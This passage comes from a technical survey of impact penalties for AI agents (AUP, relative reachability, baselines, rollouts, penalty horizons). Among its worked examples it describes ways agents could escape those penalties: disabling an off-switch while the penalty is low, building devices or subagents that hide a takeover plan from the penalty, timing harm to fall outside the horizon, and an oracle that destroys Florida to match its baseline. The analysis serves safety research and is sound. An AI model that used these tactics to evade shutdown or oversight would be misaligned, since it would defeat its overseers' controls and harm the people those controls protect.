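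Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a point for every step on which the vase is whole. Its value is 20 while the vase is intact and about 0 once it breaks, so breaking the vase adds about 20 to the penalty. Designers don't have to choose this goal themselves. In the first experiments, the auxiliary rewards were random numbers assigned to states, and most random goals lose some value when a large part of the world becomes unreachable.

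Easily reversible actions cost little. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that if an agent can travel between two states in at most k steps either way, no goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ in value between them by more than

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a change that takes three steps to undo shifts each value by at most 2.85, while a permanent change can shift it by up to 20.

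Relative reachability penalises only losses, while AUP also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that avoids being shut down keeps its ability to pursue nearly every goal, which is a gain compared with being off. A penalty on losses alone would ignore this.

### Forecasts inside Q-values

For each goal, an AUP agent learns a single number that estimates how much reward tends to follow a given step. A consequence counts only if it changes one of those numbers. AUP can therefore penalise the agent for breaking a vase even if the agent never predicts that the vase will break, as long as it has learned that less reward tends to follow steps like that one.

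A penalty based on changes in the Q-values of auxiliary goals can exclude consequences that the agent foresees. If all the factory agent's auxiliary goals concern its tanks and machines, poisoning the town changes none of their Q-values, so the penalty omits the deaths even if a separate part of the agent predicts them. The deaths would change the Q-values of random goals defined over complete states, but an agent in a large world has to define its goals over the part it observes.

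Q-values do handle chance well. Each Q-value is an expected value, so AUP subtracts one forecast from another, as in Armstrong's difference of predictions. If the hurricane will strike one of 100 regions, the agent can be given 100 auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if a particular region is struck. Opening a window randomly changes which region is struck but leaves each expected value at 0.01, so the penalty is 0. Steering the hurricane to region 17 raises one value by 0.99 and lowers the other 99 by 0.01 each, so the penalty is 1.98.

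Comparing individual outcomes loses this advantage, as it did for the predicted difference. The average penalty for opening the window is then 1.98, the same as for steering. Krakovna and colleagues define their penalties on pairs of states, but implemented them assuming a deterministic world, where the problem doesn't arise. Lindner and colleagues recommended in 2021 that impact penalties compare probabilities averaged over outside disturbances, but knew of no concrete method that did so. AUP's expected values already meet part of this recommendation, although they reduce each distribution to its average.

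Learned Q-values also contain errors, and the penalty is often a small difference between two large numbers. If the agent estimates values near 20 with a standard error of 1, two independent estimates will differ by about 1.1 on average, even for an action that changes nothing. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent could directly learn the difference between the Q-values of acting and of inaction, instead of estimating each separately.

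### A vase on a conveyor belt

Both penalties need a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a vase towards the end of the belt, where it falls off and breaks. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then leave it alone.

| Baseline | The vase in the baseline, some time after the rescue | What the agent tends to do |
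|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Whole, at its first position on the belt | Leaves the vase in safety |
| Inaction since the start | Broken | Puts the vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | Whole and off the belt, as in the real world | Leaves the vase in safety |

With the inaction baseline, an unbroken vase counts as a deviation, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. If the penalty for this deviation is 1 point per step, an agent that keeps the vase safe for the remaining 18 steps loses 18 points. It can avoid most of this loss by collecting its 50 points and then returning the vase to the belt, which is called offsetting. Agents with this baseline and a discounted version of relative reachability did this. The penalty caused the damage, since an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 in the same environment.

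One version of relative reachability avoided the problem. It set γ to 1 and counted only losses of reachability. Since the agent could always put the vase back on the belt, taking it off incurred no penalty and left nothing to offset.

The starting-state baseline works here because the designers happen to want the vase kept whole. In the sushi restaurant, the same baseline led agents with either penalty to interfere with a customer's meal. Only the stepwise baseline gave good results with both penalties in both environments. With it, the agent is penalised once for the rescue and not for standing still afterwards.

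### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline has its own weakness, which appears when the agent puts a vase on the belt instead of taking one off. Suppose the vase will fall two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is whole, as it would be if the agent had done nothing. On the next step, the baseline starts from the real state, with the vase already on the belt. The vase therefore falls in the baseline too, and the agent is never penalised for breaking it.

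Q-values look ahead, but they don't solve this, because a Q-value assumes that after the action the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal as well as it can. An agent whose goal was to keep the vase whole would take it off the belt again, so the Q-value for that goal hardly falls. A one-step comparison therefore misses any delayed effect that the agent could still prevent, whether or not it will.

*Inaction rollouts* remove this assumption. The agent simulates two futures, one in which it takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the beginning. It then compares them at later steps. Krakovna and colleagues compare all later steps, with decreasing weight:

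RV(s) = (1 − γ) × [ V(s₀) + γ V(s₁) + γ² V(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀ is the state s, s₁ is the state after one null action, and so on, and V is the value of an auxiliary goal in each state. Let V be 1 while the agent could still have a whole vase and 0 once the vase is broken. If the agent never puts the vase on the belt, every term has V = 1 and the total is 1. If it puts the vase on the belt, only the first two terms have V = 1, so with γ = 0.95 the total is 0.05 × 1.95, or about 0.10. The penalty is the difference, about 0.90, whereas the one-step comparison gave 0. Turner and colleagues use a simpler version that compares the two futures at a single later step, which must come after the vase falls for the penalty to include the break.

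### The off-switch

Turner and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two time steps. The only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the agent is on. With γ at 0.95, disabling the switch immediately has a value of 1/(1 − γ), or 20. They give waiting one step a value of γ/(1 − γ), or 19, because the agent can still disable the switch at the second step. The one-step penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1.

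By the paper's own definition, the penalty should arguably be even lower. The agent is still on while it waits, so that step also earns a point, which makes both values 20 and the penalty 0. Either way, the agent receives little or no penalty for permanently escaping shutdown.

A rollout gives the comparison the designers intended. In one simulated future, the agent disables the switch, does nothing more and stays on, with a value of 20. In the other, it does nothing throughout and is off, with a value of 0, so the penalty is 20. If the task is worth 5 points and each unit of penalty subtracts 1 point, the agent disables the switch under the one-step penalty but not when the penalty uses a rollout.

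The agent has no chance to disable the switch after the second step, so even a one-step comparison at that step would give a penalty of about 20. The one-step penalty therefore encourages the agent to disable the switch early, while the penalty for doing so is still low.

### What the simulated agent does next

An inaction rollout simulates what happens if the agent takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and, in the rollout, can't prepare for its landing because it can no longer act. If the laundry robot hops over a toy on the floor, the simulation shows it crashing into the hall table, and the robot is penalised for damage it was never going to cause.

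The opposite problem arises on a winding road, where, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a car will crash at almost any moment if the agent does nothing. If the agent spills coffee on the seats, the rollout and the baseline both end in a wrecked car and differ only in whether there is coffee in it. Suppose the crash comes after two steps and makes the coffee irrelevant. With γ at 0.95, the penalty for the spill is then about a tenth of what it would be on a straight road. If the agent compares the two outcomes only at a single step after the crash, it isn't penalised for the spill at all.

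Freezing also means that the agent gets no credit for later preventing harm from its own actions. In an example that Lindner and colleagues repeat, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase unless somebody closes the door. The rollout leaves the door open, so the agent is penalised for the vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it always closes the door behind it. AUP would penalise it again for closing the door, because closing it saves a vase that would have fallen if the agent had done nothing.

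Designers could replace the null action with a safer default. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues mention following the road, but say that such defaults are hard to define without referring to a particular task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a more general candidate, the performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human. Kosoy proposed it in a 2021 blog post to judge an agent's performance rather than its impact, but it would suit a car with a competent driver in the other seat.

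Lindner and colleagues propose that the rollout should follow the agent's current policy after the action. The robot would then land its jump and the shopper would close the door. They leave this idea to future work and do not test it. It also creates difficulties that depend on what the baseline does.

If the baseline is still to do nothing, the penalty covers everything the agent plans to do. Suppose the laundry robot stands still for one step before carrying the basket. It is penalised for that step because its rollout ends with clean laundry and the baseline rollout doesn't. If the job takes 30 steps, the robot may be penalised for the same clean laundry up to 30 times. The incentive to offset also returns, because a plan that ends by putting the rescued vase back on the belt finishes closer to the baseline and so gets a smaller penalty.

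If both futures follow the agent's policy after the first step, the agent is not penalised for standing still, but it is also not penalised for anything it was about to do anyway, which is the error that rollouts were meant to correct. For example, an agent that intends to disable its off-switch compares disabling it now with disabling it one step later, and finds almost no difference.

A penalty computed from policy rollouts would also change whenever the policy did. Turner and colleagues prove that their learning method, Q-learning, converges with their penalty, but the proof assumes that the auxiliary Q-values converge independently of the agent's main policy, so it doesn't carry over to this penalty. The agent would also need a fuller world model, because it would have to predict how the world responds to everything it does. For an inaction rollout, it only has to predict what the world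 does by itself after the action.

Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent chooses a whole plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for the same time. The agent can still offset its own effects within that period, and the penalty misses effects that appear after the period ends. They think some short-term offsetting may be welcome, such as closing a door the agent opened. They worry more about an agent that reverses changes made long ago, since people may have come to rely on those changes.

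### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grid worlds, in which the agent could move in four directions or do nothing. Each world had one possible side effect: getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bumping into a person pacing back and forth, disabling the agent's off-switch, returning a rescued vase to the conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and, in a score hidden from it, lost 2 points for causing the side effect.

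The model-free AUP agent used 30 random auxiliary goals. It explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed its best current policy for 2,000 more. It calculated its penalty from one-step comparisons of learned Q-values, without rollouts. The other AUP agents and the relative reachability agent used a perfect model of the world to plan nine steps ahead and calculate their penalties.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
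|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts (model-free) | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with stepwise baseline and rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
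| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The failures match the reasoning above. Without rollouts, AUP disabled the off-switch unless the weight λ was above 1, and with a weight that high the agent never ended an episode by reaching its goal square. Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but it used an inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains as well. The comparison is therefore better evidence about baselines and rollouts than about whether states or goals are the better unit.

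Delayed effects mattered in only two of the five worlds, one where the shutdown came after two steps and one where the vase fell off the end of a short belt. No episode lasted more than 20 steps. The agents with rollouts had a perfect model, so they never had to learn what would happen after they put something on a belt. The experiment shows that the right forecast in the right formula produces the intended behaviour, but it doesn't test whether an agent can learn such a forecast.

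Krakovna and colleagues' experiments have similar limits. The researchers also used a perfect model to work out what would have happened without the agent. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight weights and reported the one with the best hidden score. Designers of a real agent wouldn't have that score, so the results show what each penalty can achieve once its weight is well chosen.

### SafeLife

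In a grid world with a few dozen states, an agent can learn a separate value for every state. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Small disturbances can grow into large and complicated ones. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments like this one.

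Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife in 2020. The agent moves through a grid, creating or destroying cells, and earns reward for tasks such as building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect its reward. The side-effect score is the earth mover's distance between the green cells at the end of the episode and the green cells as they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

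The agent had a single auxiliary goal because learning random goals over billions of states would have taken far too long. It first took random actions for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress each of the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning Q-values for that reward, and the remaining 3.9 million steps learning the task with the attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalty. The method used a discount factor of 0.97 and no rollouts.

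The table compares the results with those of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

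Turner and colleagues also trained an agent with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. On the second and third tasks, this agent caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. Those worlds barely change on their own, so differences from the starting state measure the damage well. On the last task, where new cells keep appearing, the agent with the simple penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. AUP's advantage was clearest in this world, which changed the most, as expected from the argument about baselines.

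In the grid worlds, more auxiliary goals had meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife the agents with four or eight goals did worse than those with one. Compressing the observations into more numbers also tended to increase side effects, and the resulting goals were harder to learn. These results are consistent with errors in the Q-values obscuring the differences that the penalty is meant to measure, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Raising the penalty weight to five times its usual final value made AUP more cautious, and at higher weights the agent stopped moving.

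Turner and colleagues write that side effects were immediate in their earlier grid worlds, whereas in SafeLife "chaos unfolds over time". The side-effect score measures the green cells at the end of the episode, so it includes delayed damage, but it doesn't separate cells the agent destroyed directly from cells that died later in a chain reaction. It therefore can't show how much of the delayed damage attainable utility preservation (AUP) prevented. Three of the four tasks were static until the agent disturbed something. Delayed damage could affect the penalty only through Q-values learned from experience, and Turner and colleagues warn that these may miss effects far from the agent. In the main comparison, they evaluated agents on their training levels. In a separate test with a new level every episode, a version of AUP still reduced side effects without losing reward.

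### Imagined outcomes and later penalties

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses a method closely related to AUP. The agent learns Q-values for a set of "imaginary" environments, which work like the real one but have random rewards. It learns these from real experience, without simulating the imaginary environments. It then compares each action with the null action over a single step, and the side-effect penalty is the average loss across the Q-values. A second term uses the same Q-values to estimate how an action changes another person's situation, and rewards improvements.

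The test was a small grid world based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, breaks a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The shortest path to the agent's goal led through a vat. In the simplest version of the task, only 4% of vats survived without the added terms, and more than 99% survived with the side-effect penalty. When a person was trapped inside, an agent with only the side-effect penalty rescued them in 0.3% of cases. Adding the second term raised this to 99.8%. A penalty based on a correct prediction of damage to the vat can still lead the agent to ignore a person who can be saved only by breaking it.

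The vats break immediately, so the experiment doesn't test delayed effects. The method's learning rule could also underestimate losses when outcomes depend on chance. Each Q-value can only rise, because the agent keeps the larger of its old and new estimates. Suppose running past a vase breaks it half the time. Once the agent has run past without breaking the vase, it keeps the value of that outcome, and later breakages don't lower it. The agent then predicts a loss close to zero even though it has seen the vase break many times, whereas an ordinary average would reflect the risk.

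Work from 2026 applies the same structure to other kinds of consequence. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the agent

Y − β × HR(a, a′)

Y is the outcome of action a, HR is the rate at which a causes harm relative to a reference action a′, and β sets the weight given to harm. For example, surgery for an early-stage disease may cause complications that a less invasive treatment would avoid. Designers can specify the reference action beforehand or take it from an existing policy, so it doesn't have to be inaction. This suits medicine, where leaving a patient untreated may be the most harmful choice. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's comparison with a cautious baseline action but replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scores, so the penalty no longer requires the agent to learn to pursue auxiliary goals.

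## How far into the future should the penalty look?

An inaction rollout has to end at some step, and the penalty leaves out any effect that appears after that step. The *penalty horizon* is the span of future time over which a penalty counts consequences. Researchers have suggested horizons from an hour to a century, usually only as examples.

Suppose the factory agent seals the toxic chemical in steel drums and buries them near a town well instead of draining its tanks into the river. The drums will rust through in about 60 years. The agent can predict this, as could any engineer, so the leak is clearly foreseeable. Whether the agent has a reason to avoid the leak depends on the penalty horizon.

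### One hour, then destroy the machine

Christiano described the shortest horizon in the 2012 discussion. An AI in an insulated box has to answer a question by writing to a register, a small piece of memory. After 30 minutes, its operators destroy everything in the box except the register. After an hour, they take the register out and read it. The penalty compares forecasts with and without the AI's actions, but only for the world outside the box during that hour.

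The short horizon keeps the penalty from discouraging the useful result. Armstrong and Levinstein's message needed a special exemption, but this answer needs none because it affects the world only after the hour has ended. The penalty still discourages the AI from breaking out and seizing the signal its operators use as a reward, because a breakout would change the forecast for the outside world.

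The content of the answer escapes the penalty for the same reason. Wedrifid's oracle could foresee that its "yes" would lead to a new energy technology, but the penalty would not count any of those effects. Christiano accepted that the AI could choose its answer maliciously, and was very sceptical that anyone could prevent this. He also pointed out that the AI could send out minions that wait an hour before taking over the world, although he thought this would be hard to do without some predictable effect outside the box in the meantime.

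How much that effect adds to the penalty depends on the variables. Suppose the AI copies a small program onto a server in another country. If the variables include that server's contents, the forecast for them changes completely, and the total variation distance is 1. If the variables cover only air pressures and share prices, the distance may stay at 0 for the whole hour. A one-hour penalty can't count the takeover itself, so it has to penalize the copying.

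Yudkowsky doubted that the impact measure contributed anything. He asked whether the proposal amounted to giving the AI a goal that concerns only the next hour, limiting the length of its output, and then blowing up the computer. Christiano answered that the penalty was just a formal version of "stay in the box". He was more sceptical than Armstrong about low-impact AIs that carry out tasks in the world.

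Yudkowsky's version draws attention to how long the AI's goal lasts. If the goal ends with the hour, the AI gains nothing from a helper that starts work later. If the goal is instead for its operators to press a reward button the next day, it outlasts the penalty, and such a helper could be useful.

### A single date 50 years away

Armstrong and Levinstein's undetectability measure depends on the state of the world at one date, perhaps 50 years after the agent starts. The delay gives a small disturbance time to disappear into the noise, while the traces of a large one should remain.

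However, a penalty that measures impact at only one date can miss earlier effects. Suppose the agent cuts off the town's water for a week, and several people become seriously ill but recover. Fifty years later, a few medical records may be the only evidence. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace had a low impact, but somebody else could have badly harmed that Londoner, and the harm could also have left no trace.

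The drums are still intact after 50 years. An investigator who examined everything could find them and predict the leak, but the measure depends on how much evidence there is that the agent was ever on. A few drums in a field provide very little of that evidence, no matter how much damage they will do ten years later.

### A century, with two penalties

Turner's 2018 version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) has two time limits. The *attainable horizon* is the number of steps over which the agent estimates how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal. The *epoch* is the period within which the agent plans, and Turner gives 100 years as an example.

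For each action in a plan, the agent calculates two penalties and uses the larger:

- The *immediate penalty* compares what the agent could achieve after taking the action with what it could achieve after waiting for one step.
- The *long-term penalty* assumes that the agent follows its plan up to and including the action, then does nothing until the plan ends. It compares what the agent could achieve from that point with what it could achieve if it had stopped just before the action.

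Each penalty can count effects that the other misses. The long-term penalty may miss a month-long increase in the agent's capability, because the increase has worn off by the time of the comparison. The immediate penalty may miss the drums' eventual leak, because an agent that wanted clean water could still dig them up in time. The long-term penalty includes the leak if it happens before the comparison and changes what the agent could achieve.

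Turner recommends making the attainable horizon at least as long as the epoch. An improvement is useful to the agent only if it helps before the epoch ends, and with a horizon that long, the immediate penalty would cover the whole period. This is a sensible minimum for other penalties too, because an agent that plans further ahead than the penalty reaches can benefit from effects that the penalty leaves out. But the minimum protects people only from effects that the agent needs for its plans. The leak from the drums serves no purpose for the agent, so it could happen long after the agent's planning ends.

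The end of the epoch can also give the agent a reason to wait. If the agent buries the drums in year 1, they leak in year 61, before the comparison, but if it waits until year 50, they leak in year 110, after the comparison. Turner acknowledged that the penalty captures less long-term impact as the epoch runs out, and that agents might therefore wait. He suggested that people could commit to shutting down any agent that stays idle for a long time and then resumes work.

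In one of his grid worlds, the agent waited in a harmless way. It had to cross a dog's path, and standing idle there would have had an impact, so it stayed out of the way until near the end of its plan, when it could enter the path without having to wait in it.

The agent's record of past impacts also resets at the start of each epoch, so the agent could use up its allowance on the last day of one epoch and its new allowance the next day.

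Making the epoch endless would not help. Turner scales the penalty by the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and a paperclip's impact probably approaches zero as more time passes. If the reference impact is zero, his scheme forbids every action except the null action. The agent could instead always plan 100 years ahead, but Turner thought its later decisions would then conflict with its earlier plans because the end point would keep moving.

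Another limit comes from measuring impact by what the agent itself can achieve. In Turner's scheme, a shut-down agent can achieve nothing, so all its attainable values are zero. Suppose the factory agent expects a 90% chance that its owners will scrap it before the end of the epoch, whether or not it buries the drums. The long-term penalty then counts at most a tenth of the leak's effect, even though the town will need clean water just as much if the agent is gone.

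### A 100-step plan with no penalty at each step

A commenter on Turner's proposal described how an agent might avoid the immediate penalty throughout a long plan. Suppose the agent can seize control of its surroundings in 100 steps, and this is the best way to begin pursuing every auxiliary goal. Each step of the plan brings control one step closer than waiting would, so it normally adds a small penalty.

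The agent first builds a device that watches it for the next 100 steps. If the agent never takes the null action during that time, the device delays it by one step at the end. Otherwise, the device does nothing. Either way, the agent now gains control after 101 steps, with 100 spent acting and one lost to the null action or the delay. Because acting and waiting lead to control at the same time, the immediate penalty is zero at every step.

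Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the score for each auxiliary goal is the share of the next 1,000 steps during which the agent has control, and the penalty is the average change across the goals. Getting control one step sooner then adds 0.001 to the penalty. Suppose also that making a paperclip has an impact of 0.0001, and the agent is allowed 100 times that in total, or 0.01.

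| | Total immediate penalty | Share of the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 100-step plan without the device | 0.1 | 1,000% |
| 100-step plan with the device | 0.001 | 10% |

The remaining 0.001 is for switching on the device, which delays control by one step.

Turner agreed that the device would get past the immediate penalty, but replied that the long-term penalty would still apply. The agent calculates this penalty by assuming that it stops partway through the plan and stays idle. An agent that stops after 60 steps is one step closer to control than one that stops after 59, and the device doesn't delay either of them. In the example, these differences add up to 0.1, which is again ten times the allowance.

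The commenter then proposed a second device that would undo the agent's work if the agent became idle for the rest of the epoch. Stopping after 59 steps and stopping after 60 would then lead to nearly the same result, so the long-term penalty would count only what the device couldn't undo. If the agent completes its plan without stopping, the device never has to undo anything.

Turner answered that the clean-up would use energy and have an impact of its own. He also relied on a separate rule, *intent verification*, which allows an action only if it leaves the agent better able to pursue its main goal than waiting would. Building a device that only delays the agent breaks this rule.

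The commenter objected that the rule would also forbid useful work. Suppose it takes five actions to make a paperclip, but the best way to make many paperclips is to seize control first. After any of the first four actions, an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would abandon the unfinished paperclip and start seizing control. The rule would therefore forbid that action, because it would have gained the agent nothing. Turner accepted that intent verification might reject some good actions, but thought designers could adjust it. The discussion did not settle whether they could do so without also allowing the devices.

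The devices work because both penalties compare the agent with a version of itself that has already carried out part of the plan. Comparing the whole plan with doing nothing from the start would avoid this. In the example, the agent has control at the end of the plan, but if it had done nothing it would still be 100 steps away from control. The difference is 0.1 whatever devices it built along the way.

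### Fixed windows

Naiff and Goel's fixed window makes this kind of comparison, at the cost of allowing the agent to offset its own effects before the window closes. They also describe a 2022 proposal by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that takes this further, so that only the final state matters. Let d_t be the distance between the actual state and the baseline at step t. At each step, the penalty is

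γd_{t+1} − d_t

where γ is the discount factor. If the distance starts at zero, the discounted sum over T steps is

γ^T d_T

All the earlier distances cancel. Suppose a robot moves a chair out of its way, which puts the room at a distance of 4 from the baseline. It then puts the chair back with a small scratch, which leaves a distance of 1. With γ at 0.99, the first step adds 3.96 and the second subtracts 2.98. The total is 0.98, which is 0.99² times the final distance.

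Measuring impact only at the end of the window works for the chair, but it misses the harm from the week without water, because the people who fell ill have recovered by then. The drums also add little to the penalty if they are still intact when the window closes. A longer window would include the leak, but it would also give the agent more opportunities to offset its effects. For example, if the agent builds a footbridge for its own deliveries and has 20 years to restore the baseline, it may remove the bridge after a generation of children has come to use it to get to school.

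### Discounting as a time limit

A discount factor limits the horizon gradually. Distant effects never disappear completely, but they soon count for very little.

| Delay | Weight with γ = 0.99 | Weight with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 99% |
| 100 steps | 37% | 90% |
| 500 steps | 0.7% | 61% |
| 2,000 steps | 0.0000002% | 14% |

How far ahead the penalty looks can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose an action earns 1 point immediately and causes harm 500 steps later that carries a 10-point penalty. Doing nothing scores 0.

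| Discount factor | Immediate reward | Discounted penalty | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Take the action |
| 0.999 | 1 | 6.06 | −5.06 | Do nothing |

The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.9954. Designers who picked 0.99 to make training easier might not realise that they were also deciding how far ahead the penalty looks.

The agent can also make a harmful action worthwhile by delaying the harm. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the 10-point penalty falls below 1 point after 230 steps, and with γ at 0.999 this takes about 2,300 steps. A discount factor still has an advantage over a fixed limit, because a short delay barely reduces the penalty. Moving the harm from step 500 to step 501 removes the entire penalty under a 500-step limit, but only 1% of the remaining penalty with γ at 0.99.

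Discounting applies at each step, so how far ahead the penalty looks in ordinary time depends on how often the agent acts. For a robot that acts ten times a second, 500 steps take less than a minute. The SafeLife agents' discount factor (γ) of 0.97 halves the weight of a consequence about every 23 steps. If the factory agent acted only once a day, the drums would leak after about 22,000 steps. The leak would then count for less than a billionth of its full weight if γ were 0.999, and 11% if γ were 0.9999.

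A discount factor so close to 1 makes Q-values harder to use. A goal worth up to 1 point per step can have a total value of 100 when γ is 0.99, but 10,000 when γ is 0.9999. A 1% error in the larger value is 100 points, which could easily hide a loss of 10. If the task and the penalty shared this discount factor, the agent would also plan further ahead for its own goal.

AUP lets designers avoid this last problem. Because the agent receives the penalty when it acts, its auxiliary goals can have a longer horizon than its task. An agent could plan its work over minutes while the penalty counted effects over days, if it could estimate those effects.

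### The cost of a long horizon

A very long horizon would include more of the effects that short horizons leave out, but forecasts usually become less reliable as they extend further. A penalty that adds up effects over the whole period can be no more reliable than its least reliable part.

In the first section's example, the laundry robot's penalty was 1 for going round the vase and 4 for going through it. Suppose these penalties cover effects over the first month, and the robot estimates each with a standard error of 0.1. It will practically never rank the two routes wrongly. Suppose the designers then extend the penalty to cover the following ten years. Neither route has any further effect in that time, but the robot estimates each route's effect over those years with a standard error of 5. If the errors are independent, the robot will judge the route through the vase to have the lower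 impact about a third of the time.

Simulations can also fail completely. If a learned model has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that ruins the rest of the simulation, only 0.7% of simulations will still be sound after 500 steps.

A time limit can still exclude consequences that are predictable but unimportant to people. For instance, a limit of a century excludes the disturbed planetary orbits in the example that Naiff and Goel repeat.

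### Ending the horizon where forecasts fail

Turner left open whether designers could determine his two time limits automatically. One possibility is for the penalty to count an effect only for as long as the agent can forecast it better than by using the *background rate*, meaning how often something happens in general. For rain, the background rate is the usual share of wet days at that time of year.

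With perfect forecasts, the cut-off would often be unnecessary, because the difference of predictions is zero once the forecasts with and without the agent have both returned to the same background rate. The cut-off is more useful when the agent has to estimate its forecasts. Suppose rain falls on half of all days, and the agent runs 1,000 simulations with a window open and 1,000 with it shut. Even if the window has no effect, the two estimates for any given day will differ by about 1.8 percentage points on average. These gaps add up to a penalty of about 6.5 over a year, but only 0.27 if the agent stops after 15 days.

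However, 15 days would be a poor limit for most other things. Different quantities remain predictable for very different lengths of time.

| Quantity | How long a forecast is useful | Effect of a 15-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on a particular day | About two weeks | Removes mostly noise |
| Fuel that the agent has stockpiled | Until someone uses it, perhaps for years | Leaves out most of the period |
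| A chemical that loses half its amount every 30 years | More than a century | Leaves out the leak |
| The Earth's orbit | Up to a billion years, in the orbit example | Leaves out a change that few people would care about |

When the drums rust through after 60 years, a quarter of the chemical in the third row will remain. Nobody can forecast the weather on the day of the leak, but that doesn't make the leak less predictable. A single limit long enough to include the leak would add about 22,000 days of noisy rain estimates, so it would be better to give each variable its own limit. A separate rule would still have to exclude the orbits.

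A stockpile's eventual use may be much harder to predict than its size. If an agent collects money or fuel before deciding how to use it, forecasts of the later effects may soon be no better than the background rate. The penalty should therefore count the stockpile itself for as long as it exists. AUP does this indirectly, because a stockpile increases what the agent could achieve. But Naiff and Goel point out that an agent can avoid a penalty on its own power by creating a subagent, a separate agent that it doesn't control. If the subagent holds the fuel, the first agent's abilities may hardly change, but a variable for the total amount of fuel in the area would still include the subagent's fuel.

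Basing the limit on the agent's own forecasts also makes the horizon depend on how much the agent knows. An agent that has never learned how quickly steel rusts can't forecast the leak better than the background rate, so its horizon for the chemical may end well before year 60, though using the engineer's forecast would extend it.

A more serious difficulty is that an agent may change the background rate. Suppose a river floods the town in 1% of years, and the agent clears a forest, raising the rate to 2%. Nobody can say decades ahead which years will have floods, so the best forecast for each distant year is 2%. If the test uses the new background rate, this forecast is no better than the rate, and the penalty stops counting, even though the expected number of floods over 50 years has risen from 0.5 to 1.

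The test should therefore use the background rate without the agent, which is 1%. Even then, the measured improvement is small. A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a flood counts as 1 and no flood as 0. Lower scores are better. If the true rate is 2%, the expected score is 0.0196 for a forecast of 2% and 0.0197 for a forecast of 1%. The correct forecast improves the score by only about 0.5%, even though the agent has doubled the risk of flooding. A rule that required forecasts to score at least 5% better than the background rate would leave out the extra floods.

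## Can the agent gain by changing what is foreseen?

A penalty based on forecasts falls when the forecasts with and without the agent move closer together. Designers hope the agent will achieve this by leaving the world alone, but it could also return the world to its expected course, avoid evidence that would sharpen its forecasts, or interfere with whatever produces them.

### Restoring the expected hurricane

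In Yudkowsky's story, a sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. When the oracle realises this, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can. The same incentive can arise without predicting the weather. In his other example, the oracle's answer makes a researcher leave a partner, and the oracle does everything it can to reunite them.

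Whether the oracle gains from this depends on the baseline. Suppose the penalty is the number of variables that differ from the baseline. Destroying Florida changes 100 of them, and breaking out of the box changes 20 others. The table gives the penalty for each choice after the oracle has answered.

| Baseline | Stay in the box | Destroy Florida |
|---|---|---|
| World in which nobody switched the oracle on | 100 | 20 |
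| Starting state, with Florida intact | 0 | 120 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 120 |

Only the baseline in the top row rewards destroying Florida, because Florida is in ruins in that baseline. The same incentive made agents return a rescued vase to the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish between bad incentives caused by the baseline and those caused by the measure of deviation, and this one is caused by the baseline. The starting-state baseline avoids this incentive here, but gives agents a reason to prevent changes that people make.

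If an oracle that foresees everything gains 50 points for answering and loses 1 point for each variable it changes, it can avoid any penalty by staying silent, which scores 0. Answering and then doing nothing more scores −50, while answering and then destroying Florida scores 30. The oracle would therefore plan the destruction before it answered.

### Separate penalties for separate actions

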